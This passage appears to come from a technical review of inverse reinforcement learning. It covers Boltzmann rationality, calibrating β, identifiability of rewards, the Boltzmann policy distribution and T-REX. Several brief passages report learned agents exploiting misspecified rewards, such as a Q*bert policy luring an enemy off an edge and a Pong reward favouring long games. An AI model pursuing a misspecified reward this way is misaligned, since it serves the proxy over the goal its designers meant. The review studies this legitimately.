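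Poor planning doesn't seem to explain this difference, even though the tests involve single decisions and the games can last several rounds. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and noise levels from the tests to predict choices in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three models still earned more for themselves than predicted. More randomness is also unlikely to explain the results for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned close to the most they could and left the other player with little. Random choices could raise the earnings of a player who would otherwise give everything away, but on average only to the middle of the possible range.

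## Estimating the noise instead of assuming it

Abels and colleagues estimated the language models' β and preferences from the same choices. A learner can also measure β beforehand by watching people pursue a goal it already knows. Both methods replace a guess with an estimate, but each needs its own assumption.

### Calibration with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues measured β beforehand, both in their simulations and in their user study. The procedure has four steps:

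1. Give the person a known reward, such as a number of points for each color of tile.
2. Record the person's choices c₁, …, cₙ.
3. Find the β̂ that makes those choices most probable:

   β̂ = argmax_β Σ_k [β r(c_k) − log Σ_c exp(β r(c))],

   where r(c) is the known reward of option c and the inner sum runs over the options available at choice k.
4. Keep β̂ fixed and infer unknown rewards from new choices.

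The best-fitting β̂ makes the model's predicted average reward equal the average the person earned. Suppose a woman makes 20 choices between an option worth 3 points and one worth 2, and takes the better one 15 times. The β̂ that predicts 75% is log 3, or about 1.1 per point. Its standard error is 0.5, so the estimate is rough. With a gap of 2.2 points, she would err about once in 12 choices, and each choice would be about twice as informative. If the choices were so easy that she never erred, no finite β̂ would fit best.

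A β̂ of 1.1 per point also applies to her lunch choices only if her errors there are as large, measured in points, as in the game. If the points mean little to her, she may play carelessly but choose her lunch much more carefully.

The opposite mistake, setting β̂ too high, can do more damage. Suppose the woman who drives to work by the old road plays a route-finding game for points and almost never errs, so the learner estimates a β̂ of 5. As before, it then compares "prefers the new road by 1" with "prefers the old road by 1". Each morning she takes the old road now multiplies the odds of the second, false hypothesis by 148, whereas the default β̂ of 1 would multiply them by only 2.7. The estimate doesn't carry over to her commute because the game measured how well she reads a map, and she takes the old road out of habit.

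Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method assumes that an experimenter can "incept" a reward into someone's head, which they say has worked in a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere. They chose this method because it is simple, and suggest that in practice one could fit β without knowing the person's reward by averaging over the possible rewards.

### Estimating β and the reward together

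Averaging over rewards means choosing the β with the highest value of

P(D | β) = Σ_R P(D | R, β) P(R).

Behavior reveals only β times the reward. If a woman picks lunch A over lunch B 73.1% of the time, β times the difference in reward is 1. A learner whose prior favors reward differences of about 2 will infer that β is about 0.5, while one whose prior favors differences of about 0.5 will infer that β is about 2. Observing more lunch choices does not settle which is right, so the learner needs other information to fix the scale.

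One option is to normalize the reward, as in the earlier example of the commuter whose two weights had to sum to 1. His log odds were 0.75 for taking a train that was ten minutes faster and 0.25 for avoiding a change of trains. Suppose a second commuter cares half as much about both. His log odds are 0.375 and 0.125, and the learner gives him the same weights as the first, with a β of 0.5 instead of 1, as if he cared just as much but made more mistakes. This does no harm when the learner picks a train for him, but it matters if the learner has to weigh his time against someone else's.

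A known difference in reward also fixes the scale. Suppose some of the commuter's choices are between identical journeys with prices £1 apart, and he picks the cheaper one with log odds of 0.5. If the learner measures reward in pounds, β is 0.5, so saving ten minutes is worth £1.50 to him and avoiding a change 50p. This method mixes calibration choices with ordinary ones, and it works if he is as careful about prices as about times.

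### Noise that varies with known characteristics

The learner can also use differences in reliability between people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give conditions under which this works for people who compare AI models' answers. In their model, a person with characteristics x prefers answer 1 to answer 0 with probability

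1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) [r(1) − r(0)])), where σ(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

The function σ(x) replaces β. The learner takes ψ₀ and the features ψ as given, and estimates the coefficients γ together with the reward r, which everyone shares.

Liu and colleagues require that ψ₀ not be zero everywhere, because otherwise doubling γ and halving the reward would leave every probability unchanged. Suppose experts prefer the better of two answers with log odds of 2 and novices with log odds of 1. If the learner sets σ to 1 for experts and estimates how far novices differ, it finds a reward gap of 2 and a σ of 0.5 for novices. The learner gets the ratio between the two groups' σ values from the data, but the scale of the reward depends on the value fixed for experts.

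This requirement is necessary but not sufficient. If σ is 1 + γ₁ for experts and 1 + γ₂ for novices, ψ₀ is 1 for everyone, yet the learner can still double both sums and halve the reward. A further assumption rules this out. Let θ be the reward weights, and let each block of the information matrix I measure how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves as the parameters in its subscript change. The matrix

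I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ

must be positive definite. In other words, any small change to the reward must worsen the fit even after γ adjusts to compensate.

The algorithm alternates between small improvements to θ and to γ. The proof that it converges also assumes that the annotators and answers are varied, that the two sets of parameters interact only weakly, and that the starting guess is close to the truth. Estimating γ widens the confidence intervals for the reward.

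Liu and colleagues applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators. They fixed the coefficient of the first component of each annotator's profile at 1, which sets both the scale and the sign of the reward. If the true coefficient were negative, the best fit would reverse the reward and rank the worse answers first.

The estimated coefficient was 0.283 for annotators aged 55 to 64 and 0.203 for those somewhat familiar with language models, each relative to a baseline group. The 95% intervals extend less than 0.01 to either side, which is probably too narrow because they treat all comparisons as independent, although each annotator contributed about 28 on average. The coefficients may also reflect taste, because the model has only one reward, so a group that likes different answers from the majority will look unreliable.

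### One β for each demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for differences in both noise and taste. They assume that demonstrator i chooses action a with probability

P_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s, a)),

where Q_i is the action value under the reward weights θ + ε_i, allowing for noise in later choices. The weights θ are the true reward, which all the demonstrators share, and ε_i is the systematic error in how demonstrator i perceives it. When the learner updates θ, it multiplies each demonstrator's evidence by β_i, so noisy demonstrators count for less.

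Behavior reveals only the product β_i(θ + ε_i). Suppose this product, for each minute saved, is 3 for one taxi driver and 1 for another. Different values of the shared reward θ fit this behavior equally well. It could be 1 per minute, with no bias and β values of 3 and 1. It could be 2, with both β values equal to 1 and biases of +1 and −1. It could also be −5, with both β values still equal to 1 and biases of +8 and +6.

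Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of several that maximize the likelihood. If nothing restricts the biases, every θ maximizes it, so the inferred reward depends on how the algorithm searches. In their gridworld, the algorithm first fits θ to all the demonstrators together, then adjusts the biases and noise levels. In the neural network version, it penalizes large biases. Both procedures favor a reward close to what the demonstrators have in common.

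In the gridworld, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators with 40 trajectories each, under 121 combinations of noise and bias. On average, the policies from their method performed 30.3% better than those from maximum entropy IRL, which can only match the average demonstrator. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased. But the simulation drew each bias independently around zero, so the biases tended to cancel. If all five demonstrators had shared a bias, the method would have treated it as part of the true reward.

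They also tested the method on two Atari games, adding recordings of skilled human players to simulated expert play. The method scored 17% higher on average than the algorithm it extends. The human recordings came from screenshots with different colors and timing, so the test may have measured tolerance of mismatched images more than tolerance of human error. The test also measured game scores, not the accuracy of the inferred reward.

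### One β for each state

People also find some situations harder than others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β a function of the state, so that a trajectory ξ has probability

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ_{s in ξ} β(s) R(s)),

where β(s) and R(s) are both weighted sums of the same state features. (Lerner writes the formula with costs in place of rewards.)

With a single demonstrator, swapping the two sets of weights leaves the formula unchanged, so the learner cannot identify which set is the reward. Lerner solves this by observing several people who share a reward but differ in β(s). The reward is then the set of weights they have in common, though its scale must still be set.

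The formula is also identical to the ordinary trajectory model with a reward of β(s)R(s), so a low β on an icy road describes a driver who hardly minds being on ice rather than one who steers badly there. To represent bad steering, β(s) would have to multiply the action values at that state.

The evidence for this model is slight. Lerner generated behavior from the model in a small gridworld and recovered the parameters, but did not run the planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game.

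### One β for each feature of the reward

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and forgets about the laptop on the table. Their model gives every feature φ_i of the reward its own β_i:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(ξ)).

If the distance to the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, either θ_i is near zero because the person does not care about the laptop, or β_i is near zero because the person was not paying attention. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

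The proposed solution is to change β_i. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them, and a language model removes those that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then names the remaining feature, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. Suppose β_iθ_i was 0.1 at first and naming the feature brings β_i to 1. The product stays at 0.1 if the person had been attending all along and θ_i is 0.1, but rises to 1 if the person had been distracted and θ_i is 1.

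Merker and colleagues compared this explanation with two other requests in a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. In one, people received no guidance, and in the other they first watched what the robot had learned. The explanation raised the true reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 0.021 on a normalized scale, while the other requests lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

Most of this difference came from how the learner weighted the demonstrations. It assigned a high β to the named feature and a low β to the rest only after an explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied those weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weights, demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017. The explanation is still useful because it gives the learner a reason to believe the person attended to that feature. It did not significantly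 reduce people's workload. Five people preferred it, and five preferred watching the robot.

The study did not test whether the method can distinguish inattention from indifference. The participants knew that all four features of the task mattered, and the explanation always named the right feature.

### One β for each answer

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to lower β̂ for comparisons that appear biased. The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the person chose, so someone who isn't fooled by a misleading question keeps a high β̂, and the learner does not discard the most useful answers to difficult questions. As in the robot study, the information that separates error from preference comes from outside the person's choices.

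### Why behavior alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some outside information is necessary. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair fits if p(R) equals the person's actual policy π.

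Suppose the learner already knows π completely, including what the person would do in every state. Every possible reward still fits, because it can be paired with the planner mentioned earlier that ignores the reward. Three fitting pairs are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
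| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for all others | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst |

It is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations would eliminate such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and argue as follows:

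1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits.
2. A short additional program applies p to R, which gives π.
3. A few more lines turn π into any of the pairs in the table.
4. Each of those pairs is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

If the true pair (p, R) fits the behavior, then so does (−p, −R), where the planner −p treats every reward as its negative. Adding the two minus signs hardly changes the length of the program.

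Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic pair is much longer than the ones in the table, because it has to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. These details do not simply follow from π, they note, since people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments. The claim that realistic pairs are much longer is a conjecture, but a plausible one, since a few lines of code are unlikely to be enough to describe human biases. The argument about the opposite reward does not depend on it.

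Program length depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest, but designing it would require already knowing that pair. Penalizing slow programs does not help either, because the reflex planner is about as fast as π itself.

The same construction works outside psychology. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a program that computes the history of the universe and labels the result a law, and would still predict every event correctly. An assistant with the wrong pair also predicts behavior correctly, but works toward the wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half of the greatest possible regret.

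### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, combined with enough data, could determine the rest. People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behavior alone.

In one example, a poker player named Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two rewards are opposites, but both lead her to call. Seeing how she reached her decision would help an observer infer which reward she has, if the observer could tell which steps represent the odds and which represent Bob's manner. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, if the observer assumes she wants the same thing in both games.

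Calibration data help in a similar way. If the driver earns points in the route-finding game and changes her route when the points change, she is not acting by reflex. If she earns many points, she is not choosing the worst action. If she gives up points now to earn more later, she is not taking the highest immediate reward.

These tests do not rule out one strange planner, which pursues assigned goals sensibly but ignores the person's own. A preference for simple planners does not rule it out either, because it takes only a few more lines of code. The learner has to assume that people plan for their own goals roughly as they plan for assigned ones, much as Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption is reasonable, and it is enough to reject the idea that the driver hates everything she does. But she plans carefully in the game and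 not at all on her way to work, so the assumption would still lead the learner to conclude that she prefers the old road.

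## The Boltzmann policy distribution

The driver's habit misleads the usual learner because the Boltzmann model assumes that she makes a new choice of road every morning. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead models a person as drawing a whole policy at random, with better policies more likely, and keeping to it, so her errors persist.

### Drawing a policy instead of a trajectory

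The trajectory model gives a sequence of states and actions τ the probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(β Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)).

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential to policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, the total discounted reward it earns on average. This is the Boltzmann policy distribution, or the policy model for short. A policy can itself involve chance, such as taking the old road on nine mornings out of ten.

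The two models make different use of the past. If a learner with the trajectory model already knows the reward and the current state, the person's earlier actions do not change its prediction of the next one. In the policy model, every action is a clue to which policy the person drew, so the prediction averages over the policies that remain plausible:

P(a | s, history) = ∫ π(a | s) P(π | history) dπ.

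### A commuter with three routes

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with a commuter whose routes A, B and C are worth 4, 5 and 1. The commuter takes route A on four days in a row, although B is better. The Boltzmann model still predicts B for the fifth day with 72% probability, while the policy model predicts A with 73% probability.

The 72% corresponds to β = 1. The policy model gives 73% at the same β if J covers a single day's reward and every mixture of the three routes is equally likely before the reward is considered. With those settings, the full predictions are:

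| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model, every day | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| Policy model, day 1 | 35% | 46% | 19% |
| Policy model, day 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |

On the first day, the policy model assigns B a much lower probability, so the same β does not correspond to the same noise level in the two models.

The example holds the reward fixed, so habit is the only possible explanation for the four days on route A. In IRL, the learner can also revise the reward and conclude that the commuter likes route A best.

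### How much evidence a habit gives

The policy model limits how far a habit can push the learner toward that conclusion. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose the driver has only two possible policies, always taking the old road and always taking the new one. The learner compares "prefers the new road by 1 a day", which is true, with "prefers the old road by 1 a day". With γ = 0.9, a gain of 1 every day gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If β = 0.1, β times the difference in return is 1.

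A driver who prefers the old road therefore draws the old-road policy with probability 73.1%, and one who prefers the new road draws it with probability 26.9%. After the first morning on the old road, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favor of the false preference. That morning also reveals which policy she drew, so under either preference her later choices are certain, and the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 for as long as the habit lasts. If the learner instead assumes independent choices with the same β of 0.1, each morning multiplies the odds by e^0.1. After 100 mornings they are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

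The limit does not depend on there being only two policies. However long the learner watches, the most it can discover is the person's exact policy π. The odds between two rewards then change by the factor

exp(β [J₁(π) − J₂(π)]) × Z₂ / Z₁,

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns of π under the two rewards, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the constants that make each distribution over policies sum to 1. If returns are bounded, this factor is finite. For the driver, it equals the evidence from 1/(1 − γ), or ten, independent mornings.

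Tempering also reduced the driver's odds to 2.7 to 1, but only when the learner was given the number of mornings to count as one decision. The policy model doesn't require that number, but its limit on the odds depends on β and γ instead. The limit rises to 22,000 to 1 with γ = 0.99, which counts a lasting habit as 100 mornings, or with γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

The limit applies to good evidence too. Suppose a woman really decides on her lunch afresh each day and picks lunch A 73.1% of the time. With enough observations, an ordinary Boltzmann learner's probability that she prefers A approaches 1. Under the policy model with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the odds of "prefers A by 1" over "prefers B by 1" never exceed 1.6 to 1, because the model treats her steady 73.1% as a single draw.

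The learner needs new draws to learn more. If the driver moved to another town and drew a new policy there, her choice would add an average of 0.46 nats of evidence for her true preference, so ten towns would typically give odds of about 100 to 1. Other people with the same preference provide new draws only if their errors are unrelated to each other. If an outdated road sign keeps 20 such drivers on the old road, a learner that treats them as independent reaches odds of 485 million to 1 for the false preference.

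### Which policies are likely before the reward counts

The formula exp(β J(π)) needs a base measure, which sets how likely each policy is before reward is taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities at each state independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. Its parameter α controls how consistent people are assumed to be. At α = 1, all mixtures of actions are equally likely. At α = 0.2, the value they chose, most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state. With two actions, 67% of policies choose one of them more than 90% of the time in a given state, compared with 20% at α = 1.

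For the driver, the base measure affects how quickly the odds for the false preference approach the limit. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, they are:

| Mornings on the old road | Independent choices | Two fixed policies | Dirichlet, α = 0.2 | Dirichlet, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Predictions depend more heavily on the base measure. In the commuter example, changing α from 1 to 0.2 raises the predicted chance of route A on day 5 from 73% to 92%. These predictions come mostly from the base measure, since without any reward they would be 71% and 91%. A learner can therefore predict a habit well while using hardly any information about what the person wants.

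These base measures treat the two roads alike. A learner that knows people tend to stay on familiar roads could give the old-road policy nine times the weight of the new-road policy. Seeing someone take the old road, whether on one morning or a thousand, would then give odds of only 1.25 to 1 for the false preference. The base measure can therefore encode knowledge about biases, but somebody has to supply that knowledge, and the Dirichlet version contains none. The Dirichlet version also doesn't represent similarity between states, so a habit at one junction provides no evidence about a similar junction unless the return links the two or the neural network that approximates the distribution happens to treat them alike.

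### Computing the distribution

A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in every state, so there are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector z and outputs action probabilities. Each value of z gives a different policy. In a small gridworld where a person carries apples around an obstacle, z had two components. One came to control which way the person went around the obstacle on the way out, and the other controlled the way back. For the cooking game Overcooked, z had 1,000 components.

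The network's policies should earn a high return but also be varied. Minimizing the KL divergence from the network's distribution to the policy model means maximizing

average of β J(π) + entropy of the distribution over policies.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can improve the first term. The second is very hard to calculate in such a large space, so Laidlaw and Dragan train another network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the first network's policies from those drawn from the base measure. When the discriminator is optimal, its score d(π) is the log of the ratio of π's probability under the first network to its probability under the base measure. The average score equals the negative entropy, up to a constant. The first network therefore maximizes the average of βJ(π) − d(π), which rewards good policies and penalizes those the network produces too often.

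To predict a person's next action, the learner must work out which values of z fit the actions so far. One method, variational inference, approximates the posterior over z with independent normal distributions and updates them after each action. It is slow and can't represent two separate explanations at once. The other method predicts the next action without computing the posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan draw 50,000 policies, simulate one episode with each, and train a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to predict each action from everything that came before it.

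### Predicting people in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two players cook soup and deliver it in a cramped kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings from an earlier study by Carroll and others, in which pairs of people played in three kitchen layouts. Each recording lasts about three minutes, or 1,200 time steps. At every step, each method predicted which of six actions a player would take next.

In all three layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing. The policy model with the transformer predicted nearly as well as behavior cloning, a form of imitation learning that trains a network to copy people's actions. With variational inference, the policy model predicted less well. Behavior cloning needed recordings of other people playing in the same kitchen, while the policy model started with only the rules and the reward and adapted to the player during the episode. For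 example, when one player made the same poor move each time a situation recurred, the policy model began to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is, because most of the players' actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a method can score well just by predicting that people will stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the Boltzmann model did better, though still not as well as the policy model or behavior cloning.

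The other reason is that nobody fitted the noise level, β, to the people in the recordings. Both models used β = 10, roughly the lowest value at which the simulated players still earned much reward. A Boltzmann model with β = 0 guesses at random, so the best-fitting β cannot do worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it. Some of the model's failure may therefore come from a wrong noise level rather than from the assumption of independent errors.

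In a test more relevant to IRL, Laidlaw and Dragan removed the reward and trained the transformer on policies drawn from the base measure. This version seemed to rival both behavior cloning and the full policy model, but mainly because it kept predicting "stay". When "stay" actions were excluded, it predicted badly. The reward therefore does contribute to the policy model's predictions, as it must if a learner is to infer the reward from behavior.

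The results also support the assumption that people are consistent. With the transformer, α = 0.2 gave better predictions than α = 1 in every layout, although these were the only two values compared. In the apple-carrying gridworld, the policy model had its largest advantage with simulated people who always went around the obstacle the same way. It also did better than the Boltzmann model with simulated people who picked a direction at random each time, because the Boltzmann model kept giving some probability to their turning back halfway, which they never did.

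### Cooking with a simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan then trained a robot player to cooperate with people, using each human model as its training partner. They tested the result with a network trained to copy human players from separate recordings. No people took part in this test, but the earlier study had found that scores with such a network correlated well with scores with real people.

Robots trained with the Boltzmann model tended to do poorly. Those trained with the policy model did better in all three layouts. Their scores approached those of robots trained with a behavior-cloned partner but did not always match them, falling short in a layout called Forced Coordination.

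Robots that remembered their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots without memory, even with twice as many rounds of training. If people have lasting habits, a robot should be able to use memory to adapt to them. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train. Another possible explanation is that the test partner, which had learned from many people at once, blended their habits into average behavior, leaving less for the robot to discover than a real person would. In that case, the test is weak evidence about whether memory would help with real people.

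### Nobody seems to have tested it on unknown rewards

In all of these experiments the reward was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that better models for predicting people should also improve reward inference, but they leave the question to future work. They also argue that no learner could find the right reward with the Boltzmann model if it fails to explain people's actions even under a known reward. This claim is too strong, because a Boltzmann learner still found the true preference of the woman who decided on lunch once a fortnight, even though she violated the independence assumption. Better predictions do not guarantee a more accurate inferred reward either, as Steinhardt and Evans showed with the person who spends 99 days on boring tasks.

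No test of the policy model in reward inference seems to have been published since. The tests Lerner planned but did not run would have compared the policy model's predictions with those of the state-dependent model, but would not have evaluated the rewards it infers.

The formula such a test would need is older than the model. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on policies for each reward and derived the likelihood

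P(D | R) = ∫ P(D | π) P(π | R) dπ.

Multiplying the probabilities the transformer already gave to the person's actual actions, each conditional on the earlier ones, yields P(D | R) for the reward used in training. But training the policy network for one kitchen and one reward took about 50 million simulated time steps. Repeating that for 1,000 candidate rewards, the number in Ghosal and colleagues' gridworld, would take 50 billion, unless a single network could take the reward as an extra input.

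*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) presents a related method that does infer rewards. It puts a prior on how much return the person's policy loses compared with the best one. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call this more natural than specifying a formula such as the Boltzmann rule. The method first infers the policy from the behavior, then draws a tolerance ε from the prior and spreads its belief over all rewards under which the policy loses less than ε.

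This method also limits how much evidence a habit provides. Suppose the tolerance ε has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The old-road policy loses nothing if the driver prefers the old road and 10 if she prefers the new one. The tolerance exceeds 10 with probability 37%. Only then does her true preference, for the new road, remain possible, and the method gives the two preferences equal probability. The learner ends up with odds of 4.4 to 1 for the false preference, however many mornings it observes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did not test the method on lasting habits. Their simulated demonstrators either followed the Boltzmann rule or explored at random 1% of the time.

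### The assumption that people do nearly their best

The policy model still assumes that people usually draw good policies. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that it may perform poorly for someone very far from optimal, but they take the Overcooked results as evidence that people are generally close enough. The Overcooked players shared an explicit goal in a short game, whereas people who err through addiction or neglect may be much further from optimal for years.

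As long as the base measure favors neither road, the old-road policy is more probable under the reward that makes it the better policy, so the driver's habit always counts against her true preference for the faster road. Under the policy model, other evidence can still outweigh the habit. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 5 to 1 that she prefers the faster road, perhaps because most people do. After a hundred mornings on the old road, the policy model leaves the odds at 1.8 to 1 in favor of that preference, while a model of independent choices with the same β would leave them at about 4,400 to 1 against it.

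This protection disappears when β is too high. At β = 1, the limit of 22,000 to 1 would overwhelm the same prior. β is also harder to calibrate than in the Boltzmann model, because it now describes how good a person's policies are across separate draws. Twenty choices in one familiar game may all come from a single policy, so they provide little information about β even if they identify that policy precisely. To estimate β, a researcher would need to watch many people pursue known rewards, or watch one person do so in many unfamiliar settings.

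## Learning from rankings of demonstrations

The methods described so far need some assumption about how far people fall short of their best. Another approach needs only a ranking of their attempts. Even if two demonstrations are both poor, knowing which is better gives a learner evidence about what counts as improvement, and the learner can use that evidence to outperform both.

### A waiter who spills drinks

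Suppose a trainee waiter carries three trays of ten drinks each and spills eight drinks on the first trip, six on the second and four on the third. A robot that copies his average trip spills six.

Maximum entropy IRL can do even worse. It picks the reward per spilled drink that makes the predicted average six spills. If a waiter who didn't care would be equally likely to spill any number from zero to ten, he would spill five on average. Because six is more than five, the learner infers that the trainee slightly enjoys spilling, by about 0.1 per drink, and a robot that plans with this reward spills all ten.

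Suppose someone ranks the trips from best to worst, starting with the one with four spills and ending with the one with eight. If the reward is a weight times the number of spills, only a negative weight fits the ranking. The best plan is then to spill nothing, even though the waiter spilled something on every trip.

The ranking gives the sign of the weight but not its size, because a larger penalty always fits a perfect ranking better. It also can't distinguish the effects of features that change together. If the three trips took 20, 30 and 40 seconds, a reward for slowness explains the ranking equally well, and a robot that learned this reward might never leave the kitchen.

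### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built this idea into an algorithm called T-REX. A neural network gives each state s a reward r(s), and a trajectory's total is the sum over its states. T-REX assumes that the ranker places trajectory j above trajectory i with probability

P(j above i) = exp(Σ_{s in j} r(s)) / [exp(Σ_{s in i} r(s)) + exp(Σ_{s in j} r(s))].

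The loss sums −log P over the ranked pairs, where P comes from the Boltzmann model with β̂ = 1, applied to a choice between two trajectories. T-REX therefore doesn't need to model how the waiter spills drinks, but it assumes a particular form of noise in the ranker's judgments.

Training has four steps:

1. Rank a small set of demonstrations from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs.
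2. Repeatedly pick two demonstrations, cut a piece of equal length from each, and label the piece from the higher-ranked one as better.
3. Train the network to predict these labels.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high learned reward.

The second step turns a dozen demonstrations into thousands of training pairs, but some pairs are mislabeled because a good run can contain bad stretches. Brown and colleagues also required, for most of the Atari video games they tested, that the piece from the better run start no earlier than the piece from the worse run. This favors rewards that rise as the game goes on.

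Most of the demonstrators were programs at early stages of training. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrators' runs by true score. The table shows how far three simulated robots traveled. Higher-numbered sets contain better demonstrations.

| Robot and set | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
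| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every set except the second Ant set. With the worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, the robot learned to crawl as the demonstrator did, but faster. The "ranked by time" column shows results from ranking runs by when they occurred instead of by score, on the assumption that later runs are better because the demonstrator was still learning. This works about as well in most sets.

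### When the ranking is wrong

To test how wrong rankings affect T-REX, Brown and colleagues first randomly swapped neighboring runs in the Hopper ranking. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. They then paid online workers to compare videos of Atari games, with six votes per pair. They used the majority's choice and dropped pairs that ended in a tie or "not sure".

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
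|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance, because each comes from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the true score.

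The waiter example shows why random ranking errors do limited damage. If a ranker wrongly prefers the trip with eight spills to the one with four 15% of the time, the best-fitting reward for the four-spill trip is still higher, by log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. It stays higher as long as fewer than half the comparisons are wrong. But a ranker who consistently judged waiters by their speed would mislead the learner no matter how many trips they compared.

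T-REX can score highly without learning the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the policy still earned points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games, much as the robot waiter's might favor slow trips. Brown and colleagues also checked the reward directly by comparing predicted and true scores for runs better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

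T-REX was also trained on recordings of human novices, ranked by true score. It beat the best player in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, where players must navigate mazes while balancing several aims.

### D-REX

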